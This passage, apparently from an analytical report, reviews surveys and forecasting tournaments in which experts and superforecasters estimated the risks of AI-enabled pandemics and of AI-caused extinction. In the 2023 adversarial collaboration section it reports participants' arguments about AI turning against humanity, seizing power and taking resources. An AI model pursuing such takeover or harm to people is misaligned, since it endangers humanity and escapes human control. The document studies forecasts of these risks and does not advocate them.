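Williams and colleagues also fixed the capability and varied the safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against attempts to get round their restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA had to screen customers and orders. Two people who agree about the capability and the value of the safeguards could therefore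 give estimates that differ by a factor of about three because only one of them expects governments to act.

The median respondent thought AI would not match the top team on the named test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had misjudged the pace of progress even though their conditional estimates were similar.

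### More agreement on direction than on size

Hardly anyone in these studies expected more dangerous capabilities to lower the risk. Most disagreement was about how much the risk would rise and how high it had been to begin with. The cybersecurity experts' estimates of the effect differed several-fold even though researchers supplied the baseline. In METR's survey, where participants chose their own baselines, some participants' odds still differed by more than fortyfold when they supposed the same result.

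The design of the studies may make the agreement on direction look stronger than it is. Some of the cybersecurity experts said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimates each time. The researchers in the later study said that seeing all the tasks together might have had a similar effect on their experts. The scenarios also left out much that could make a more capable AI system reassuring. The cybersecurity experts had to assume that criminals already had full access to the system, and nobody asked them whether defenders would benefit more. Experts might also disagree about whether a mixed result raises or lowers risk, as in the earlier example of a very capable model that behaves well.

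### What small panels and hypothetical results can distort

A panel of eight or nine people can easily miss a minority opinion. If one in ten experts holds a view, there is a 43% chance that a random panel of eight will include none of them. Small panels can also exaggerate a difference between groups. With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can move a long way if one or two people change their minds.

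Medians can also hide how much individuals disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a laboratory trial. The median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of the participants gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Even without the top and bottom quarters, estimates for this carefully defined event only a few years away differed by a factor of 200.

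Hypothetical results have a different weakness. Someone who imagines AI beating virologists may also imagine many other advances, and then be less impressed when the result arrives without them. The two biology surveys allow a rough check. The median estimates in the first implied that the virology result would raise the risk to about 1.5%, but participants in the second, conducted after that result was public, still gave a median of 0.3%.

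That comparison does not prove that the first group overreacted to a hypothetical, because the second panel had a different mix of people and its definition of an outbreak also included one that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some of its members may not have known about the virology result, or may have expected better safeguards. Still, the estimate people give for a hypothetical may differ from the one they give once it comes true.

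In its laboratory trial, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from summer 2025. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group had completed all three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters' median predictions had been 12% without AI and 27% with it.

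Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's outcome. As one would expect after a disappointing result for AI, more of them lowered their estimate of outbreak risk (26) than raised it (nine), and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The other 30 left their estimate unchanged, which can be reasonable, because a sceptic who had expected AI to be of little help would have learned little from the trial.

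Parry and colleagues also asked how outbreak risk would change if a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimated risk only about doubled even though laboratory success was five times as likely with AI, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than whether a novice can complete the tasks.

This survey also partly tests Cooke's idea of trusting the people who do best on checkable questions. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before the trial results and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat lower than the full group's. Before the results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range narrower than the full group's but still spanning a factor of more than 70. Skill at predicting a laboratory trial also may not carry over to predicting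 outbreaks.

Estimates did become noticeably closer in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that learning the real result and seeing one another's forecasts both contributed. Seeing the forecasts can move people towards the group without teaching them anything new about biology. It might also explain some of the nine increases, because anyone who started near 0.005% would have seen that most others gave far higher figures. To separate the two effects, researchers could show half a panel only the trial result and the other half the forecasts as well.

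## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its scored results

Studies based on hypothetical test results can show where experts disagree, but not who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 partly to find out who is. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts estimated the risk of extinction and made forecasts about the next few years that the organisers could later score. If the most accurate near-term forecasters had shared a view of AI risk, that would have been a reason to give their view more weight.

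### How the tournament worked

The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, nine in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
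2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

Every participant estimated the main risks and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They also gave reasons for their answers, and wrote more than five million words in all.

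The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. For example, a rule might impose a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if an event happens and *p*² if it does not, where *p* is the stated probability. Someone who believes the chance is 30% then expects the smallest penalty by saying 30%. The organisers also gave cash prizes for persuasion to forecasters whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

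The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-run questions they also asked participants to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded them for getting close. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The headline extinction estimates, however, are participants' own beliefs, and no payment depended on them.

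### Far apart on extinction, closer on AI progress

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and they counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the final median forecasts for events by 2100. Each expert figure comes from specialists in that risk, where there were any.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
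|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes, such as an asteroid, lead to extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups agreed about the risk from natural causes, for which the historical record provides a usable base rate, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything.

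The experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Many participants who gave low estimates of extinction argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that isolated peoples alone probably number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. This argument explains little of the gap between the groups, because the two percentages are close.

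The experts and superforecasters were closer on what AI would be able to do. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities. The median expert expected such a system in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. For an AI system that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The organisers also found little difference between the short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the least worried third.

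The groups disagreed again about AI's effects on society. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. METR's later survey found a similar pattern, with more agreement about AI research than about its consequences.

### What four months of argument changed

During the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger does not put much weight even on this change, because it was statistically significant assuming the forecasts were independent, and participants had spent months talking to one another and reading the same news.

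The arguments varied in quality. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters asked why they should trust one philosopher's opinion. Those exchanges were unproductive. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate changed their forecast.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule, but they suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated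 how worried other people were.

The lack of convergence is weak evidence for this explanation, since people with different priors can follow Bayes' rule and stay just as far apart in log-odds. People who disagree about the later steps from capability to harm would also be expected to make extreme forecasts only about the distant future. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain by priors, but it does not show that the believers were wrong about AI.

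### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The organisers published the results that September in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions concerned AI performance. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

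| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that result was under the experts' forecasts of AI progress than under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them.

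The experts' advantage disappeared on the full set of questions, which also covered biological weapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

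The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate. This is only a possibility, because the tournament had just nine climate experts.

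Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

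The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly. This helped their forecasts on most of the questions but hurt them on AI benchmarks, the questions closest to the dispute about AI risk.

### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

The organisers used the scores to test whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about long-term risks. They divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates for several of these risks, but found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

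The tournament would probably have detected a strong correlation across all participants, but it could easily have missed a weak one, or a moderate one among AI specialists. About 160 people gave an estimate for extinction by AI. If the analysis included all of them, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.22, which would account for 5% of the variation in risk estimates, and about a one in four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. Among the 32 AI specialists alone, the correlation would have had to be about 0.48 for the same 80% chance.

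Luck in the scores makes any link between forecasting skill and risk estimates harder to detect. Each person answered only some of the questions, and a few surprising outcomes could change their score a lot. Suppose skill has a correlation of 0.4 with low risk estimates, but only 0.5 with scores. If the luck is unrelated to the risk estimates, the correlation between scores and low risk estimates would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, just below the level the study could reliably detect. The near-zero results make a strong link between skill and risk estimates unlikely, but they do not rule out a weaker one.

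A year before the scoring, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that worried and unworried participants had made such similar short-run forecasts that the outcomes might not help much in deciding which group to believe. If the worried group gives an event 60% and the unworried group gives it 50%, its occurrence favours the worried group's forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Better short-run forecasts also may not indicate better judgement about extinction, because a forecaster might predict the price of hydrogen or a benchmark score correctly without having any insight into whether people can control very capable AI.

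Neither group has scored better across all the questions, so policymakers can't use the scores to choose between their estimates. The choice can matter a lot. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used the tournament to estimate whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm if it also made engineered pandemics more likely. The yearly extinction risk he derived from the experts' forecasts was 140 times the one he derived from the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures made faster science harmful for anyone who valued the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold was vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and the 2025 scores give him little reason to change his view or to hold it more confidently.

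### Selection, effort and incentives

Critics have questioned who took part. Only 32 of the experts worked on AI, so the AI medians reflect the views of few machine-learning specialists, and some of the experts were graduate students or worked at think tanks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement regard AI as a leading threat. Karger accepts that this was a "convenience sample" that does not represent experts in general, and says he would recruit more systematically next time. But he notes that the experts' extinction estimates were similar to those in earlier studies. The superforecasters were also self-selected. Three superforecasters told him they did not want to join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than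 superforecasters in general.

Engagement also fell over the months. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and some participants later complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Karger says some conversations were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. He replies that critics can always say participants should have spent longer. The 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, who engaged with one another much more closely, also produced little convergence.

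The incentives are harder to fix. Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and survival would be weak evidence about which group forecast better. The experts' median implies a 97% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%, so survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

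Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers avoids waiting for the outcome, but it may reward knowledge of the group more than knowledge of the risk. Participants who were best at these predictions gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). This may not support the sceptics, because superforecasters did better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

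Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median probability of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100, between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. The organisers then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, whatever it was, so the second answer is not obviously better than the first. A member of the institute's staff thought that experts and superforecasters would be less swayed, but the organisers had not yet tested this when Karger gave his interview.

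### What the experts' lead on AI questions implies

Other evidence also indicates that superforecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores, superforecasters by the widest margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts underestimated it by less.

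This is a good reason to trust AI experts more on how soon AI will reach a given capability. It is also a reason for superforecasters to raise their risk estimates, and a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. The organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree.

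| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| By AI, with nothing supposed | 2% | 0.225% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, but the experts' tripled, so the experts' estimate was still about six times as high, down from about nine. Only 78 superforecasters and slightly more than 20 experts answered, and the second question covered extinction from any cause. Still, the superforecasters' own answers suggest that being wrong about whether AGI was coming would explain only a small part of their disagreement with the experts. They might raise their estimate more if AGI arrived much earlier than 2070, but the survey did not ask about that.

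The rest of the disagreement is about what happens after such a system exists, which the AI questions did not test. Someone who foresaw the MATH score has shown good judgement about how fast models improve, but not about whether safeguards will fail or how governments will respond. Superforecasters earned their reputation partly on political questions, so their record may be more relevant to how governments respond than to benchmarks. But Karger also points out that this record comes from ordinary times, and that if AI changes the world very quickly, people close to the technology may be better able to predict what will happen.

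The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of nine; if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of less than 1.1. The organisers also plan to compare accuracy with risk estimates again, using forecasts made about eight years ahead.

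## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Karger had hoped that the 2022 tournament would bring people's estimates closer together, and afterwards wondered whether its design had prevented this. He told Rodriguez and Harris that participants met only on an online platform, had no fixed hours to spend on a disagreement, and had no moderator to find out why two of them weren't converging. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. If the two sides disagreed mainly because they had never engaged properly, eight weeks of close contact should have narrowed the gap.

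### Two groups chosen to disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All of them had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and stood out for the quality of their explanations. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. The team began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions, so both groups included skilled forecasters as well as experts.

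The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, the human population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. Even a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if humanity later recovered.

The researchers asked participants for three to ten hours of work a week. The median sceptic put in 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant 31. The researchers gave the sceptics extra work by asking them to read a set of essays making the case for concern. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

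Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the main risk. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started discussions on an online forum and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative.

### Small changes, partly caused by the news

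| Group | Stage | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptical | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

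Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they became more worried as a group.

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20%, the same change as in the group's median, because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Of the other three, one had revised the base rate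 for extinctions caused by humans, one now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was somewhat more likely, and one gave no reason. The debate therefore explains only part of the group's small change.

These reactions to the news also cast doubt on how well people can predict their own changes of mind. When asked about particular AI policies, concerned participants often said that adopting them would make little difference to their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent with the reactions to the news, and they list it among the study's limitations. The two responses could still be consistent, because a broad shift in public attitudes might matter more than any single law.

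Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Dividing each group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by these medians suggests that the concerned group thought humanity would have about a 63% chance of never recovering from such a disaster, and the sceptics about 12%. These figures are rough because a collapse could also happen more slowly. In the tournament, the corresponding figures for extinction were much closer, at 25% and 18%. The sceptics in the 2023 study were thus more confident than the concerned group that humanity would survive and recover, but the groups would still have been far apart without that difference, because the concerned group thought the initial disaster 32 times as likely.

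### Could each side state the other's case?

After the tournament, some readers suspected that superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments for concern, and others that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas at the end of the project by asking everyone in a survey for the three best arguments on each side.

The two groups gave much the same account of the arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants named the same points when they summarised the sceptics' position. Both groups listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the pressure on AI developers to be less cautious as arguments for higher risk.

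The concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive seems to have come across less well. It comes first on the group's own list but is missing from the researchers' list of arguments the sceptics attributed to the group. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to mention precaution, the idea that people should prepare for an extremely dangerous possibility even if it is unlikely. Some sceptics may have thought the concerned participants were arguing for caution when they meant that the danger was not especially unlikely.

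Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some on both sides still thought the others had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against attributing the disagreement to misunderstanding or poor engagement as "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone who can list an opponent's arguments has heard them but might still not see why a thoughtful person finds them convincing. The researchers accept that deeper understanding might take longer to develop.

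Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. The researchers collected forecasts on dozens of possible cruxes, most about events before 2030, and estimated that any one of these could account for roughly 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They did not ask how the forecasters would respond if several surprising things happened together.

### Agreement over a thousand years

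The groups looked much closer when the researchers asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, they added a survey about a cluster of bad outcomes from AI. The cluster included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale in the world's median country. (The median country at the time, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.)

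| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a total risk over the millennium of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over centuries.

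Much of this narrowing comes from counting more kinds of harm, so it does not show that the two sides agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will come. The concerned group's odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 208 times the sceptics'. For the wider cluster of harms with the same deadline, they were about 6.5 times as high, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduced the ratio to about 1.6. In log-odds, the wider definition accounts for roughly 70% of the total narrowing and the longer period for the rest.

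The two groups also had different disasters in mind, as their estimates for particular outcomes by 2100 show.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |
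| People develop powerful AI but do not deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |

The sceptics thought a large fall in well-being through misuse was twice as likely as the concerned group did. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction differed by a factor of 600. Two people can both put the risk of "a bad outcome" at a third, but if one fears that people will use AI to make life miserable and the other fears that AI will exterminate humanity, they would probably want different precautions.

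The factor of 600 reflects a dispute about what goals an advanced AI system would have. Sceptics argued that only a small share of possible goals would favour getting rid of humanity, and that violence and deception have significant drawbacks. Gus, a sceptic, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow sceptics would call that high. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that somebody will eventually give a very capable system a goal without limits, and that systems made safe by restricting what they can do would be too weak to stop it. Others in the concerned group thought AI might kill people as a side effect of taking the Earth's resources.

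The groups also differed about how soon AI's capability would give it power over people. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. The researchers asked when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

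In written explanations and three follow-up calls, the sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even if AI could do most cognitive work, a "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources, and these might take much longer to develop than mental ones. Useful training data might run out. People might also choose not to deploy powerful systems widely, or find them too expensive. Two sceptics said they would change their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as humans do.

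The agreement about the next 1,000 years is also weak evidence of a shared view, because nobody has shown that people can forecast that far ahead. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts beat simple base rates on some questions 25 years ahead, although they were far less accurate than over short periods. Forecasters who gave an estimate of 30% or 40% for the next millennium may partly have meant that they didn't know.

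The two sides may disagree less about policy than about the size of the risk. Some sceptics found their own estimates alarming, and one thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of ten might still agree on measures such as making AI companies legally liable for harm, though he had not tested this. Agreement seems more likely on measures with small downsides than on those with large ones, such as halting AI development, where the size of the risk matters more.

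### How much the study can show

With only 11 people in each group, one or two could move the group's median. Participants within each group also disagreed widely, and the researchers suspect that they were measuring many views of AI risk instead of two.

Choosing people for their extreme disagreement made the arguments easier to study, but it makes the results a poor guide to experts in general. The sceptics had also kept their estimates below 1% during a tournament that encouraged participants to persuade one another. Undecided people might have changed their estimates more.

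The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate. Such a group would have helped show how much of the change in the concerned participants' forecasts came from events outside the project. It might also have revealed persuasion that does not show in the medians, if the news would otherwise have pushed the two groups further apart.

Open Philanthropy's role is another reason for caution. It paid for the study, suggested concerned participants and helped choose the sceptics' reading, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused any future catastrophe. Any resulting pressure would presumably have made the sceptics more concerned, but their views hardly changed, so it probably does not explain the lack of convergence. It could have affected which concerned views the study represented.

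Very small probabilities are hard to interpret. The lowest estimate among the sceptics rose a thousandfold during the project, from one in a billion to one in a million, and it is unclear what either number meant to the person who gave it. In their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, close to the answer he gave, about one in 50,000. If a single comparison can move an estimate that far, a change in the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% means very little.

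Participants may also have had social reasons to hold their positions. Each group said it would learn more if people it trusted changed their minds than if people on the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people treat the opinions of those they trust as evidence. But someone reluctant to break with colleagues might give the same answer, and the study could not separate the two explanations. The researchers also noticed that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, and would like to investigate whether personality affects views on AI risk.

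Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but some learned from their joint studies when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. The AI forecasters, by contrast, had mostly arguments to go on and could not run an experiment to test whether a superintelligent system would turn against people.

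### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

People who have heard the arguments less often may change their minds more readily. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the critic of Carlsmith's estimate, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions.

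About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

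| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Bayes' rule would predict this pattern if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. An expert who has already taken an argument into account has little reason to change their estimate on hearing it again. This may help explain why the participants in the 2023 study changed their estimates so little, since many already knew the main arguments.

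However, the evidence about experts is thin. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

Learning may not fully explain the newcomers' response, either. They had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, also had a stake in the result. The second survey took place straight after the event, so it did not measure whether the changes lasted.

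In one respect, the talk moved the audience further apart. Before it, people's estimates had no significant relationship to how much they knew about the subject. After an hour of hearing the same arguments, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more.

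## Which measurements were expected to narrow the gap

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants and researchers also came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. They scored each question on how much each side would learn from the answer and whether it would bring the two sides closer.

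### How much one person expects to learn

For each question, a participant gave three probabilities: their current estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 (*p*), the chance that the answer would be yes (*q*), and their estimate of catastrophe if it was (*p*₁). The researchers calculated the estimate after a no (*p*₀) from the other three:

*p*₀ = (*p* − *q* × *p*₁) / (1 − *q*)

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects to change their estimate on learning the answer. The study used this formula:

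VOI = *q* × KL(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × KL(*p*₀, *p*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *a* is from an old one *b*:

KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* × log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

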